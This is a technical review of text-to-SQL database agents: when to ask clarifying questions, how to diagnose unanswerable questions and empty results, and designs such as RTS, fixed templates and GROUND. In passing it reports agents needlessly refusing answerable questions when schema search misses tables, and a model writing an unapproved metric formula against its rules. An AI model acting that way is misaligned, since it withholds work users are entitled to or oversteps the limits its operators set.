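An agent that has found two readings can still answer at once, provided it states which one it used. Let *p* be the chance that it picked the reading the asker meant, and *d* the chance that the asker notices a wrong assumption. Let *c* be the cost of one more exchange and *L* the cost of acting on a wrong figure. Asking always costs *c*. Answering costs nothing if the reading is right. If it is wrong, the asker either notices and corrects it, at cost *c*, or relies on the figure, at cost *L*. Asking is therefore better when

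c < (1 − p)[dc + (1 − d)L].

Suppose a clarifying exchange takes two minutes and an unnoticed wrong figure wastes an hour. If the agent's reading has an 80 percent chance of being right and half of all askers would notice a mistake, answering without asking wastes 6.2 minutes on average, so the agent should ask. If the chance is 95 percent and four in five askers would notice, the average loss is about 40 seconds, and the agent can answer and state its assumption. For the quarterly sales question, the agent has little basis for choosing a reading unless it has the company's definition of a quarter.

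The agent can also give the alternatives along with the answer: "$750 for January to March, or $640 if you meant February to April." An asker who meant either period then has the figure without another exchange. Xu and colleagues tested a version in which the model first decides whether a request can be read more than one way, then computes an answer for each reading separately. In simulated conversations, this approach needed 35 to 41 fewer user turns per 100 requests than asking a clarifying question.

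Commercial assistants mostly don't do this. According to Xu and colleagues, Snowflake's Cortex Analyst rejects questions it classifies as ambiguous and suggests other wordings, and Databricks' Genie asks for clarification where it has been instructed to. When these products do answer, they choose one interpretation and state it.

Answering every interpretation of a question works when the answers are a few totals, but not when they are long lists of rows or when the question leaves many separate choices open. "Sales in the Northwest" could also mean sales to customers who live there, which brings the retail example to eight totals. The agent could give two of them and ask about the rest. A manager with a sales target of $700 who sees the figures might also choose the definition that meets it, though no study here tested this risk.

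If the asker picks an interpretation, the agent should keep the original question and add the choice as one clause. Xu and colleagues found that the share of correct results was 8.5 to 10.5 percentage points higher with this method than with rewriting the question, which sometimes changed a formula or dropped a column.

### When the readings agree closely enough

Switching from the store's region to the customer's adds $20 to each of the four totals, so the calendar-quarter gross figure rises from $750 to $770. If a manager wants only a rough idea of the quarter, the agent needn't ask about a difference of less than 3 percent and can state which region it used. If a bonus depends on reaching $760, the same $20 determines whether it is paid. The acceptable gap depends on how the figure will be used, so a single percentage threshold would be wrong for some questions.

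Sometimes the question itself includes a threshold. If the manager asks whether Northwest sales exceeded $500 last quarter, the answer is yes under all eight readings, which range from $560 to $770, so the agent can reply without asking which one the manager meant.

Liang and colleagues turned this into a rule that an agent should ask about a choice only if changing that choice alone changes the answer, and should stop asking once every remaining combination gives the same answer. They tested it on 120 artificial sales tasks, each with one choice about the question's meaning and three about duplicate records. Agents that followed the rule asked about 0.8 questions per task, while an agent that asked about everything asked four per task, 79 percent of them irrelevant. Both approaches always reached the right answer. An agent that ran one query and never asked was wrong in 580 of 1,920 trials.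 The perfect scores depend on the test's design, in which the right reading was always among the listed options and the simulated users always answered truthfully.

### What questions gain and what they cost

Asking a single question can help an agent choose the right databases much more often. In Luo, Wu and Xu (2026), *DSABench*, agents first had to work out which databases in a catalog they needed. In 105 of the 815 tasks, the request had two readings that called for different databases. On these tasks, agents running on four models chose exactly the right databases in 18 to 20 percent of trials without asking, and in 58 to 61 percent when they could ask one question. Among the trials in which an agent asked, the choice changed from wrong to right in 43 to 46 percent and from right to wrong in about 2 percent.

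The test favored asking. Each task had exactly two preset readings that counted equally, so an agent that always chose the same one could score at most 50 percent. A simulated user answered clearly whenever the agent's question addressed the ambiguity. About 40 percent of choices were still wrong after the agent asked.

Getting an answer also doesn't guarantee a correct query. Sullutrone and colleagues ran eight open models in conversations with simulated users. When the models first had to classify the question themselves, they asked for clarification in only 41 percent of the ambiguous cases. When told the kind of ambiguity, the models asked in nearly all cases, but they produced a correct query for only 32 percent of the ambiguous questions drawn from BIRD databases and 40 percent of those from Spider databases. Reviewers judged only 75 percent of a small sample of the reference queries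 to be correct, so the true success rates may be somewhat higher. An agent should still check its query after receiving a clarification and before reporting the figure.

Li, Gong and colleagues (2026) show in *Beyond Correctness* that asking more questions can make an agent more accurate, but that many of the questions may be wasted. They told an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 how many questions to ask about each of 171 requests, which had an average of 3.6 known ambiguities. Accuracy rose from 64.9 percent with two questions to 88.9 percent with ten. But at the ten-question setting, only 4.8 questions per request addressed a known ambiguity. Another 2.9 concerned details that did not matter, and the simulated user could not answer 1.8. Roughly half the questions were wasted even though every request was ambiguous, and on clear requests every question about meaning would be wasted.

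The agent stopped asking questions too early when left to decide for itself. Even when told to plan its questions in advance, it planned 4.1 on average and asked 3.3, often because a few answers had made it confident enough to write the query. Li and colleagues then kept the planned questions in a list outside the model and blocked the final query until the agent had asked or deliberately dropped each one. The share of known ambiguities it asked about rose from 80.8 to 87.5 percent, and the share of requests with both a wrong answer and an ambiguity it hadn't asked about fell from 10.5 to 8.2 percent.

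All these experiments used simulated users, who never gave up on an agent that asked too many questions. The results show how many questions were needless, but not how many real askers would have stopped replying.

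## Questions the database cannot answer

A clarifying question helps only if at least one reading of the request leads to a valid query. The request for customer satisfaction by store has no such reading, because the retailer doesn't record satisfaction. The agent finds only that nothing in the schema matches "satisfaction", and it would find the same if the data existed but its search had missed the right table.

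### Six causes of a failed match

The right next step depends on why the match failed. The examples here come from the invented retailer.

| Cause | Example | Check | Where the case goes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The search missed the table | Orders by store region, when the search found orders but not stores | Search again with the full list of tables | Back to the agent |
| The data has another name | March takings at Tacoma (the column is called amount) | Look the word up in the glossary and column descriptions | The agent, which answers and states the match |
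| The data is in another database | Staff hours at Tacoma, which the payroll system records | Search a catalog of all the company's databases | An agent or analyst with access to that database |
| The asker lacks permission | Spokane's sales, for a manager who may see only Tacoma's | Compare the request with the asker's access rights | The person who grants access |
| Nobody has defined the concept | Number of loyal customers | Search the approved business definitions | The owner of those definitions |
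| The data does not exist | People who entered the Tacoma store without buying | Ask the data's owner whether anyone collects it | The asker, with an explanation |

An agent should run these checks roughly in this order, because the early ones use few resources and don't need a person. It should conclude that data doesn't exist only after ruling out the other causes, because a search can fail to find a column that exists.

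An agent can needlessly refuse many questions when a search fails to retrieve the data it needs. *GROUND* (Pillai, 2026) tested Claude Opus 4.8 on questions about a synthetic car-retail database. With the complete schema, the model wrote queries that ran for 95 percent of the answerable questions. That figure fell to 65 percent when a keyword search chose which tables to show the model, partly because the model rejected requests for data the search had missed.

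People make the opposite mistake when they see only search results. In *PRACTIQ* (Dong, Ashok Kumar and colleagues, 2024), SQL experts classified questions using a schema and a selection of stored values. They often marked a question about a missing value as answerable because they assumed the value existed and the search had failed to find it.

Missing permission can also look like missing data. Many databases list only the tables that an account may read, so an agent running under the asker's account can't tell a forbidden table from one that doesn't exist. It could if it had a catalog of table names to search without reading the data, but its reply might then reveal too much. A manager who reads "You don't have access to the table of planned store closures" learns that closures are planned. It is safer for the agent to say that the data available to the manager can't answer the question,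 and to send the details to whoever grants access.

When a question uses an undefined concept such as "loyal customers", the asker can often supply a working definition, perhaps "customers with at least three orders this year". The agent can then answer and state the definition it used. But if another manager counts anyone with two orders, the company has two figures for loyal customers, so the request should still go to someone who can settle the definition.

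### Why there is always a nearest column

Many agents search a large schema by similarity. A model converts the question and each column's description into vectors, lists of numbers that point in similar directions when the texts have related meanings. The usual score for a question vector *q* and a column vector *c* is the cosine of the angle between them:

sim(q, c) = (q · c) / (‖q‖ ‖c‖).

Every column gets a score, and the agent keeps the highest-scoring ones even if none of them holds what the asker wants.

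Suppose the retailer starts asking customers to rate the courier from 1 to 5 after each delivery. A search for "customer satisfaction" might now score the delivery_rating column 0.66, order status 0.41 and order amount 0.22. These scores are invented, but the ranking is plausible because satisfaction and ratings often appear in the same texts. The agent averages the ratings for each store and reports that customers are most satisfied with the Tacoma store.

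| Store | Average delivery rating | Orders returned |
|---|---|---|
| Tacoma | 4.5, from two ratings | 1 of 3 |
| Spokane | 4.0, from three ratings | 0 of 3 |
| Phoenix | 2.0, from one rating | 0 of 1 |

The Tacoma store ranks first by delivery rating and last by returns. Both queries run, but neither measures customers' satisfaction with the store. A customer who likes the Phoenix store may still give a low delivery rating because the courier was careless.

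A minimum similarity score would not reliably prevent this substitution. The correct match for "takings", the amount column, might score only 0.48 because its name is so general. A threshold high enough to block delivery_rating would block amount too. The score measures how closely two descriptions are related, not whether the column records the quantity in the question.

The agent can check this by comparing the request with the column's definition, including who gave the rating, what they rated, and when. Here customers rated the courier, so the agent should look for a satisfaction survey in the company's other databases. If it finds none, it can reply, "We have no record of customer satisfaction, but we do have customers' ratings of the courier. Would those help?" The manager can still use the ratings, but should call them courier ratings.

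### Which gaps models notice

PRACTIQ was an early attempt to classify unanswerable database questions by the part of the query that fails. It has four such categories, illustrated here with the retailer's data.

| Category | Example |
|---|---|
| Missing result column | What is customer satisfaction by store? |
| Missing filter column | How many orders came from customers over 65? |
| Missing filter value | What did the Boise store sell? |
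| No link between tables | Which website visitors placed an order? (The table of visits has no customer number.) |

Dong and colleagues created many of the examples by changing the database instead of the question, for instance by removing the value that a question from Spider needed. They argue that this resembles real use, since people often ask questions without knowing what the database contains.

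Models had to sort questions into nine categories: these four kinds of unanswerable question, four kinds of ambiguous question, and answerable questions. The best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, got 74.3 percent right, or 77.4 percent when given exactly the stored values it needed. SQL experts averaged 88 percent on a sample. The models are now two years old, so their scores are mainly of historical interest. The categories are still useful for finding where a query fails, but they don't show where to send the case, because a result column can be missing for any of the six reasons above.

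In *Query Carefully*, Saxer, Aigner and colleagues (2025) tested how well a model detects different categories of unanswerable questions on OncoMX, a 25-table database of cancer biomarkers. GPT-4o drafted questions that the model should decline, and the researchers selected ten for each of eight categories. They gave Llama 3.3 70B the schema, rules for recognising such questions, and examples of questions it should and shouldn't answer. The table shows Llama's best results for five of the categories.

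| Type of question | Example | Detected |
|---|---|---|
| Not a database question | Why a gene causes cancer in only some patients | Nearly all |
| Missing column | The 3D structure of a gene's protein | Nearly all |
| Outside the database's subject | Biomarkers mentioned in Nobel Prize research | Nearly all |
| Missing value | Genes overexpressed in Martian cancer tissue | 50% |
| Several matching columns | The "score" for a gene in lung cancer | 30% |

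The schema explains much of this pattern. The model can see from the list of columns that none of them holds protein structures, but it has to guess whether a particular tissue is present because the schema does not list every tissue. Searching the stored values would help more with these questions than a better prompt. When several columns matched, the model usually picked one and wrote the query, much as models did with ambiguous questions in PremiseSQL.

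The examples in the prompt made a large difference. Rules alone caught about 35 percent of the unanswerable questions. Adding only answerable examples raised this to 49 percent, adding only unanswerable ones raised it to 43 percent, and adding both raised it to nearly 80 percent. The unanswerable examples did not lower accuracy on 99 answerable questions, but only about 60 percent of those answers were right with or without them.

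Each category had only ten questions, so the results are rough. Detecting five of ten is consistent with a true rate from about 24 to 76 percent. The unanswerable examples also came from the same set of 80 questions, and the researchers chose those most similar to the question being tested. A company's own agent would rarely have such similar examples.

These failures are probably common. Saxer and colleagues cite a study of a commercial text-to-SQL product in which 20 percent of users' questions were ambiguous, out of scope or otherwise problematic, compared with the 5 percent assumed in the earlier example of a company receiving 1,000 questions.

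### Catching a wrong link as the model writes it

An agent can also look for trouble during schema linking, before any SQL exists. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable Text-to-SQL with Adaptive Abstention*, do this by reading the model's internal states. Their system, RTS, works as follows:

1. A small language model, DeepSeek-7B, writes a list of the tables that the question needs. It produces one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word, and it can write only names that exist in the schema.
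2. On training questions, the researchers compare this list with the correct one. The first token that departs from the correct list is a **branching point**. If the list should be "orders, stores" and the model writes "orders, customers", the branching point comes where "customers" starts to differ from "stores".
3. The researchers replace that token with the correct one and let the model continue, which exposes any further branching points. More than 90 percent of the wrong lists had only one or two.
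4. Each layer of the model produces a vector for every token, known as a hidden state. For each layer, RTS trains a small classifier to recognise branching points from these vectors, then keeps the five best classifiers.
5. On a new question, the classifiers examine each token as the model writes it. If their combined verdict allows for a branching point, RTS stops, asks a second model, or asks a person.

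The same procedure works for columns. The researchers use hidden states instead of the model's probabilities because, after training on schema linking, the model gave nearly every token a probability close to 1, whether the token was right or wrong. The classifiers separated right tokens from wrong ones well, with an average AUROC of about 0.97.

A conformal step, which sets thresholds from questions with known answers, converts each classifier's score into a set of possible labels. The set can contain "branching point", "not a branching point", or both. At the chosen setting, each set should contain the correct label at least 90 percent of the time. RTS then combines the five sets by repeated majority votes, which lowers this statistical guarantee to 80 percent.

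That guarantee holds only on average over tokens, and only if new questions resemble those used to set the thresholds. A detector that never raised an alarm would also meet it if fewer than one token in five is a branching point. The test results are better evidence that RTS finds errors.

| Results on BIRD | Tables | Columns |
|---|---|---|
| Correct lists without abstention | 79.7% | 75.3% |
| Correct among the lists RTS completed | 98.9% | 97.4% |
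| Questions stopped because the list would be wrong | 19.1% | 22.0% |
| Questions stopped although the list would be right | 12.8% | 13.5% |

Out of every 100 questions, the model would have listed the wrong tables for about 20. RTS stopped 19 of those lists, along with 13 that would have been right. When a second model checked whether the flagged tables were relevant, needless stops fell from 12.8 to 2.2 percent, but more errors got through, and only 90.8 percent of the completed lists were correct.

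When RTS is used with human help, a person says whether a flagged table or column is relevant and, if it isn't, which one to use instead. The model then continues from the corrected name. In the main test, which assumed that the person always answered correctly, about 97 percent of table lists and 96 percent of column lists were right. RTS interrupted about a third of the questions, including 14 in 100 where the model needed no help.

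Chen and colleagues also put questions from RTS to ten students with no SQL experience and ten who knew SQL. With the beginners' answers, 96.2 percent of table lists and 93.3 percent of column lists were correct, compared with 98.3 and 95.8 percent for the experienced group. Beginners' accuracy on columns fell to 89 percent for the hardest questions. The researchers cite names such as T-BIL, which few people outside medicine would recognise as total bilirubin. The person asking can probably confirm that a question concerns stores, but a reviewer should check obscure column names.

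With human-assisted RTS, two query-writing models reached 64.7 and 65.2 percent accuracy on BIRD, up from 55.8 and 58.5 percent with earlier methods. Even with perfect schema links, they reached only about 66 percent, so about a third of the queries were still wrong. Today's stronger models would presumably make fewer of these errors.

It is also unknown whether RTS can recognise missing data. The questions in Spider and BIRD are answerable, so each has a correct list of tables. For customer satisfaction there is no correct list, and the model can write only names that are in the schema. The classifiers might detect something unusual in the model's hidden states, but Chen and colleagues did not test this. RTS also requires access to those states, so it cannot be used with models that a company can reach only through a provider's interface.

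### Answering only questions from a fixed set

A company can decide in advance which questions its system will answer, which avoids having to estimate whether an answer is right. *Never the Number* (Wu, 2026) describes such a system, which Wu led at Apple and sales staff used for about two years. Its central rule is that a component that can invent things may influence which question the system answers, but never the value it returns.

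The system had a few thousand question templates, with blanks for details such as the product, place and period. People who knew the data specified the table, columns and calculation for each template. For each request, the system extracted the details, asked for any that were missing and looked for a matching template. It then showed the asker the completed question, and ordinary code built and ran the query only after the asker confirmed it. In Wu's design, a language model may interpret the request and word the replies, but it does not help write the query.

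The retailer might have a template for "What were [measure] at [region] stores in [period]?", where the measure can be gross sales, net sales or number of orders. Satisfaction is not one of these measures, so unless another template covers it, the system declines and suggests questions it can answer. Wu calls this **structural abstention**, because the refusal follows from the system's structure and needs no confidence score. Statistical abstention produces a candidate answer and then estimates whether to trust it, as RTS does with its list of tables.

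A fixed set of query templates can also expose requests that look sound but have no clear answer. In Wu's example, some stores belong to both a premium and a standard class. If someone asks for sales across both classes, adding the two totals counts those stores twice. A model might generate that query without a warning, whereas the template system prompts the user to choose one class at a time.

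The system treats all six causes of a failed match alike, since each leaves it without a template. It can refuse without determining whether the data is missing, misnamed or in another database. Someone still has to investigate the refusal if the person who asked needs the answer.

The main drawback is limited coverage. A system with no template for sales by weekday will refuse that question even if the data is there, and someone has to find time to write each new template. Wu recommends the design only when askers can't check the query, questions recur in a limited number of forms, and a wrong figure does more harm than a refusal. An analyst exploring an unusual drop in sales would be better off with an agent that writes new queries. Most requests at Wu's company fell into a few families, so the first few hundred templates covered most of the demand, but he gives no percentage.

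Wu publishes no figures for accuracy, coverage or use, and says his team never counted how often the system answered directly, asked for more detail or declined. No one has tested his central claim that visible refusals serve the system's users better than fluent wrong answers. The company eventually moved to an agent that looks up names with search tools and writes its own SQL. Wu stresses that the database still does the arithmetic in the new system, but that is true of any database agent, and his own comparison lists "fluent wrong answer" as the way the new system fails.

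The confirmation step can also fail, because a user can confirm a question's wording without learning how the system interprets it. Suppose the system asks, "Do you want total sales at Northwest stores last quarter?" The manager says yes, thinking of February to April, and receives the total for January to March. A useful confirmation question would be "Gross sales, including returned orders, at Northwest stores from January 1 to March 31, 2026?" Wu warns that leaving out the basis of a financial figure creates false assurance and is worse than asking for no confirmation.

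Even a precise confirmation fails if the asker approves it without reading it, and people who see one before every answer may well stop reading them. Wu does not report how often this happened. The asker also can't detect a faulty template. If its author used the ship date where the wording refers to the order date, every user who confirms that question gets the same error without warning. But a reviewer who finds the mistake can correct it once for everyone.

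Wu's system could also replace a question the database cannot answer with a similar one it can, because it chose templates partly by sentence similarity. If the retailer had a template for delivery ratings, a request for customer satisfaction might lead to the question "Do you want the average delivery rating by store?" The user could at least see the substitution before any figure appeared.

### Governed definitions

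GROUND keeps the approved definitions but lets a language model write the query. Pillai, of the car-services company Cox Automotive, gives the model a list of metrics with their formulas and required filters, the permitted links between tables, and the asker's access rule. The definition of "service revenue", for example, includes only closed repair orders from retail customers at active dealers.

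The model returns either a query or one of four kinds of refusal. It can ask for clarification, or it can reject the question because the metric is undefined, the table or metric is unknown, or the data does not support the requested breakdown. Code checks each query against the schema, definitions and access rule. If it finds a violation, the model gets up to three chances to correct the query or decline.

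These refusals make it easier to send a case to the right place. Pillai sends requests for undefined metrics to the people who govern the definitions. When a request goes beyond the asker's permissions, GROUND answers the permitted part and notes the restriction. If the Tacoma manager asks for the retailer's total sales in March, the correct figure is $690, but the permitted part is $280. Without the note, the access rule would cause a silent error, because $280 would appear to be the total.

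In the main test, 82 of 100 questions needed a query and 18 needed a refusal. GROUND got the right values for 95 percent of those 82, while the same model with only the definitions got 50 percent. The definitions-only version broke the access rule on 35 percent of all 100 questions. It had never received that rule, so the result mainly confirms that a definition of revenue doesn't specify who may see it.

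The definitions made less difference to refusals. GROUND handled 17 of the 18 correctly, but the model handled 16 with only the plain schema. A harder test of 40 questions about US vehicle-safety data included 16 plausible metrics that nobody had defined, such as an injury rate or a complaint severity index. GROUND declined in 86 percent of the cases where it should have with Claude Opus 4.8, and in 71 percent with the weaker Llama 3.3 70B.

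Opus 4.8 failed on a request for year-over-year change in all three runs, each time writing its own formula for a metric that was not on the approved list. Some companies would welcome this calculation, since it only compares two values of an approved metric. Others would first want to decide how to treat incomplete years. GROUND's rules called for a refusal, but no code check enforced it, so the outcome depended on the model's judgment.

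Results were much better for the properties that code did check. GROUND recorded no missing filters and no access violations with any of the four models tested. This is partly because the evaluation used the same checks as the retry loop, so both would miss any violation the checks can't detect. Accuracy on the vehicle-safety data is more independent evidence, since Pillai wrote the reference queries by hand. On the 40 standard questions, GROUND with Opus 4.8 returned the right values for 97 to 100 percent, compared with 68 percent for definitions alone. GROUND used about five times as many tokens as the plain-schema version on the synthetic data and took 1.3 times as long.

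The three designs differ in what they need and in how they would treat the satisfaction question.

| | RTS | Fixed templates | GROUND |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the query | A language model | Code, from an approved template | A language model, with code checking it |
| What leads to a refusal | Signs of a wrong link in the hidden states | No matching template | A failed check or the model's judgment |
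| Customer satisfaction by store | Untested | Declines and suggests other questions | Should reject it as undefined, if the model recognises the gap |
| What the company must supply | Questions with known links and access to hidden states | A template for each kind of question | Metric definitions, permitted links and access rules |

A company could start with templates for its most common reports and use a system like GROUND for other questions about approved metrics. Wu proposes a similar combination, in which a request goes to a database agent only if no template fits. This design needs confidence scores for the agent's answers but not for choosing the route. Users also need to know whether an answer came from a template or the agent, and Wu leaves open how to show this without making them distrust both.

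## Empty results: a true zero or a wrong query

A query can come back empty even when the database holds the answer. The search for Tacoma's March returns found nothing because the agent used the status "returned" instead of the code RTN. Before reporting zero, an agent has to find out whether the query is wrong or the answer really is zero.

### Forms of an empty result

Most queries that match nothing still return a row, so a check for "no rows" misses them. The table shows how the wrong status affects four requests about March.

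| Request | Result with "returned" | Correct result |
|---|---|---|
| List Tacoma's returned orders. | No rows | Order 505 |
| How many orders were returned at Tacoma? | 0 | 1 |
| What were Tacoma's returned orders worth? | NULL | $80 |
| What share of each store's orders was returned? | 0% for all three stores | Tacoma 50%, Spokane 0%, Phoenix 0% |

NULL is SQL's marker for a missing value. SUM, AVG, MIN and MAX return NULL when no row matches, and the agent may well report that as "$0" in its answer.

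When a query groups its results, a group with no matching rows can be missing instead of appearing with a zero. A query that counts RTN orders by store in March returns one row, for Tacoma. Spokane and Phoenix are missing because neither has matching rows. Phoenix would also be missing if it had returns but marked them with a different code.

A filter value that matches nothing can also make a non-empty result wrong. If a manager asks for Northwest sales in March without returned orders, and the agent excludes the status "returned" when no rows have that value, the query excludes nothing and gives $520 instead of $440. An agent should therefore check the values in every filter, whether or not the result is empty.

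In *LLMSQL*, Pihulski, Charchut and colleagues (2025) found that queries matching no rows rarely returned an empty list. They cleaned up WikiSQL, an older benchmark of some 80,000 questions about Wikipedia tables. At first, 49 percent of its reference queries returned an empty list or NULL, mostly because the capitalization in the query and the table differed. After the researchers corrected this, 8,030 queries, or 10 percent, still matched no rows. Of these, 290 returned an empty list, 1,577 returned a count of 0, and 6,163 returned NULL. A check for an empty list would have caught fewer than 4 percent of them, though the share would differ at a company whose users ask for more lists and fewer totals.

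The researchers' own check missed one error. The question was how many people attended when the opponent was "twins", but the reference query counted rows instead of adding up attendance, and it returned 0. The cleaning program did not treat a count of 0 as empty, so it never tried other capitalizations. Adding up attendance returns NULL for "twins" and 23,849 for "Twins".

A more reliable check keeps the query's filters and joins but selects only a count of matching rows. If the original result was NULL, a count of zero means that nothing matched, while a positive count means that rows matched but the amount column was blank in all of them. For a report by group, the agent also needs the full list of groups to compare with the result.

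### Why a query matches nothing

The causes in this table call for different replies, although the result looks the same in every case.

| Cause | Example | What reveals it |
|---|---|---|
| Different spelling or format | Status "returned" for RTN | The values stored in the column |
| Filter too strict | "Large orders" read as over $500, when the largest is $200 | The range of stored amounts |
| Wrong join | Orders matched to stores by customer number | The row count before and after the join |
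| Dates outside the loaded period | Orders in 2024, when the table starts in January 2026 | The earliest and latest dates |
| Late data | Last week's orders at Phoenix, which sends its data monthly | The time of each store's last upload |
| Rows hidden by an access rule | Spokane's orders, for a manager who may see only Tacoma's | The access rule |
| False assumption | Returns at the Boise store, which doesn't exist | The list of stores |
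| True zero | Returns at Spokane in March | None of the other causes applies |

*Schema-Aware Localisation (SAL)* (2026), which describes a system for Oracle databases, gives two of these causes for empty results on its test data: a region name that matches no stored value, and dates outside the data's 1992 to 1998 range. It also says that an empty result can be the right answer to a narrow question.

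Late data is harder to recognise than a date outside the table's range. The latest order in the retail database is from March 30. If a manager asks in mid-May for April's orders, an empty result could mean that nobody bought anything or that April's orders haven't arrived. The agent can't tell which from the table alone, so it needs a record of when each store last sent its data. The earlier total of $640 for February to April also contains no April orders. If those orders are late, the total is too low, and a check for empty results won't catch the error because the query returned a number.

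Access rules cause a similar problem. The database may leave out forbidden rows without an error message, and any further queries under the same account will omit them too. If the Tacoma manager asks for Spokane's March orders, the agent will find no Spokane orders for any month. It has to know that an access rule applies and note the restriction in its answer, as GROUND does.

### Finding the condition that failed

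This is the agent's query for the Tacoma returns:

```sql
SELECT o.order_id
FROM orders o
JOIN stores s ON o.store_id = s.store_id
WHERE s.store_name = 'Tacoma'
  AND o.order_date >= '2026-03-01'
  AND o.order_date <  '2026-04-01'
  AND o.status = 'returned';
```

The agent can diagnose it with a series of counts:

1. Count the rows that pass all the filters and joins. Continue if the count is zero.
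2. Remove one condition at a time from the full query and count again. If rows appear, the removed condition is a suspect.
3. Count the rows that meet each condition alone. If a value matches nothing, list the values stored in that column and look up their meanings.
4. Count the rows before and after each join. If they disappear, check that the joined columns hold the same kind of key.
5. Compare the requested period with the dates in the table and the record of uploads.
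6. Check whether an access rule removed rows.
7. If every check passes, report the zero together with the conditions behind it.

The table gives the counts for the Tacoma query and for a correct query about Spokane's returns in March, which uses the code RTN.

| Conditions kept | Tacoma, "returned" | Spokane, RTN |
|---|---|---|
| Store, month and status | 0 | 0 |
| Month and status | 0 | 1 |
| Store and status | 0 | 0 |
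| Store and month | 2 | 2 |
| Store alone | 3 | 3 |
| Month alone | 5 | 5 |
| Status alone | 0 | 1 |

The Tacoma query returns rows only when the status condition is removed, because no row in the table has the status "returned". The status column contains "OK" six times and "RTN" once. If the glossary defines RTN as a returned order, the agent can correct the query and report order 505.

Each of the Spokane conditions matches some rows, but no Spokane order has the code RTN. This could be a true zero, or Spokane may have a return that it has not yet sent to the central database, so the agent still has to check the uploads.

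Wrong joins show up in the fourth step. If the agent had matched customer numbers in the orders table to store numbers in the stores table, there would be seven orders before the join and none after it, because customer numbers run from 11 to 13 and store numbers from 1 to 3.

Removing one condition at a time isn't enough when two are wrong. Suppose the database is case-sensitive and the agent had also written "tacoma" in lower case. Every count in the second step would then be zero, because at least one faulty condition would always remain. Counting the rows that match each condition alone exposes both mistakes.

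In a long query, a combination of conditions may cause the empty result. To find one such combination, the agent can go through the conditions once, running the query without each in turn. If the count stays at zero, it leaves that condition out of the later tests too, and if rows appear, it puts the condition back. The remaining conditions together match no rows, but removing any one of them would return some. In the Spokane example, the month is dropped, and the store and the status remain. The procedure takes *k* counts for *k* conditions, while testing every combination would take 2<sup>*k*</sup> − 1, so ten conditions need 10 counts instead of 1,023. The database can also stop at the first matching row, since the agent only needs to know whether one exists.

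### Correcting the asker's assumption

The agent can also use the remaining conditions to decide what to put in its reply. Suppose someone asks how many returned orders the Boise store had in March. "None" is true, but the retailer has no Boise store, so the store's name alone matches nothing.

Researchers who built natural-language interfaces in the 1970s and 1980s explained why such a reply misleads. Someone who knew that the Boise store didn't exist would already know the answer was "none" and have no reason to ask. The question therefore shows that the asker believes the store exists. A bare "none" is consistent with that belief and seems to confirm it. *Cooperative Responses from a Portable Natural Language Query System* (Kaplan, 1982) treats correcting such beliefs as part of what a query system should do. *Cooperative responses to boolean queries* (Corella, Kaplan and colleagues, 1984)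 applies the same principles to formal-language queries that return no results. Work in this tradition explains an empty result by listing broader queries that also fail, and suggests related queries that would succeed.

A database agent can do the same with the counts it already has. For Boise, it can reply that the data contains no store of that name and list the three stores. For Spokane, it can say, "Spokane had no returned orders in March. It took two orders that month." The order count matters because a true zero can also mislead. Phoenix may look impressive because it has no returns on record, but it has had only one order.

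### Probes and value look-ups

*SDE-SQL* (Xie, Dai and Jiang, 2025) automates much of this diagnosis. When a query returns nothing, ordinary code splits it into conditions and builds a smaller query, or probe, from each. A language model uses the probe results to identify a possible cause. It then writes more probes to test possible corrections and chooses a correction for the final query. For the Tacoma question, the first round would show that no rows match the status, and the second might try RTN.

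The system looks for five causes of an empty result. Two conditions may each match rows but conflict, usually because one uses the wrong column. The query may express the same condition twice through different columns. It may include an unnecessary table, so that the join discards rows that belong in the answer. A value may not fit its column. Or a subquery may take its maximum or minimum from rows that the main query excludes. All five are mistakes in the query. The list omits late data, access rules and true zeros, so a model that follows it will look for a mistake even when there is none.

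On BIRD, the system reached 67.67 percent accuracy with Qwen2.5-72B, an open model from 2024. Accuracy was 65.97 percent without probes in the repair step and 65.45 percent without any repair step. Probing accounted for most of the gain from repair, which suggests that evidence about the cause helps more than another attempt. The gains are small, though, since 1.7 points is about 26 of BIRD's 1,534 development questions.

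An agent can also prevent some empty results by looking up values before it writes the query. *DIVER* (Nan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) divides a question into clauses that each mention one thing to look up. A model guesses which column and value each clause refers to, then tests the guess with one of eight tools. One tool checks whether an exact value occurs in a column, another lists up to 20 distinct values, and a third returns the five stored values most similar to a phrase. Others show sample rows, blank values, column descriptions or related columns. The model revises its guess after each result, for at most five turns.

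The choice of tools matters because similarity search fails on codes. In one example, the question mentions a "state special school" and the table stores "SSS". A similarity measure scores the two as very different, but listing the column's values and reading its description makes the match clear. The same two tools would find RTN. They would work less well for a column with thousands of codes, since the list stops at 20 values.

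Nan and colleagues tested DIVER on BIRD questions without the expert hints that the benchmark normally supplies. DIVER raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 32.1 to 43.0 percent and improved other systems by 2 to 9 points. On Spider, whose databases are smaller and tidier, the extra information often slightly lowered accuracy, in one case from 82.9 to 79.4 percent. The researchers measured overall accuracy and did not count the empty results that the look-ups prevented. An agent might reasonably limit the look-ups to columns that hold codes or names.

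### Whether emptiness counts as an error

Designers disagree about what an agent should infer from an empty result. *MCI-SQL* treats it as a sign of an error. When a query returns an empty list or a count of zero, the system prompts the model to consider mismatched formats, values and joins, and to adjust its answer "to return valid results". Suggested changes include rewriting the charter number 40 as 0040, the form stored in the table, and searching loosely for similar values, then filtering on the one that fits exactly. The step that contains these instructions raised accuracy on BIRD by 1.69 points for single queries. It also handles error messages and NULL, so the separate effect of the advice on empty lists and zeros is unknown.

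*SIRIUS-SQL* (Luo, Xie and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that writes up to 32 candidate queries for a question and chooses among them partly by how closely their results agree. The system treats an empty result as a failure, like an error message or a timeout, and tries to repair the query. If the result is still empty, that candidate gets an agreement score of zero, no matter how many other candidates also return empty results.

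Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) object to such rules in *Memo-SQL*. They could reproduce the published scores of Alpha-SQL, another system that votes among candidates, only with its official evaluation script, which discards every candidate with an empty result and takes the most common of the rest. They point out that this assumes a correct query always returns something. Their counterexample is a request for customers who spent more than 1,000 on electronics in 2024 on a newly launched service, where a query could correctly return nothing.

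Suppose an agent writes ten candidate queries for Spokane's March returns. Nine correctly find nothing, and the tenth leaves out the store filter and finds order 505, which was returned in Tacoma. An ordinary majority vote picks the empty result by nine to one. Under a rule that discards empty results before the vote, order 505 wins with a single vote, and the agent reports a Tacoma return as Spokane's.

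Yang and colleagues rescored Alpha-SQL with empty results allowed. With one model, it scored 68.2 percent on BIRD, slightly ahead of their own system's 67.6 percent. They don't list Alpha-SQL's score under the original rule alongside this one, so the comparison doesn't show how much the rule had helped. They also don't count how often correct queries return nothing.

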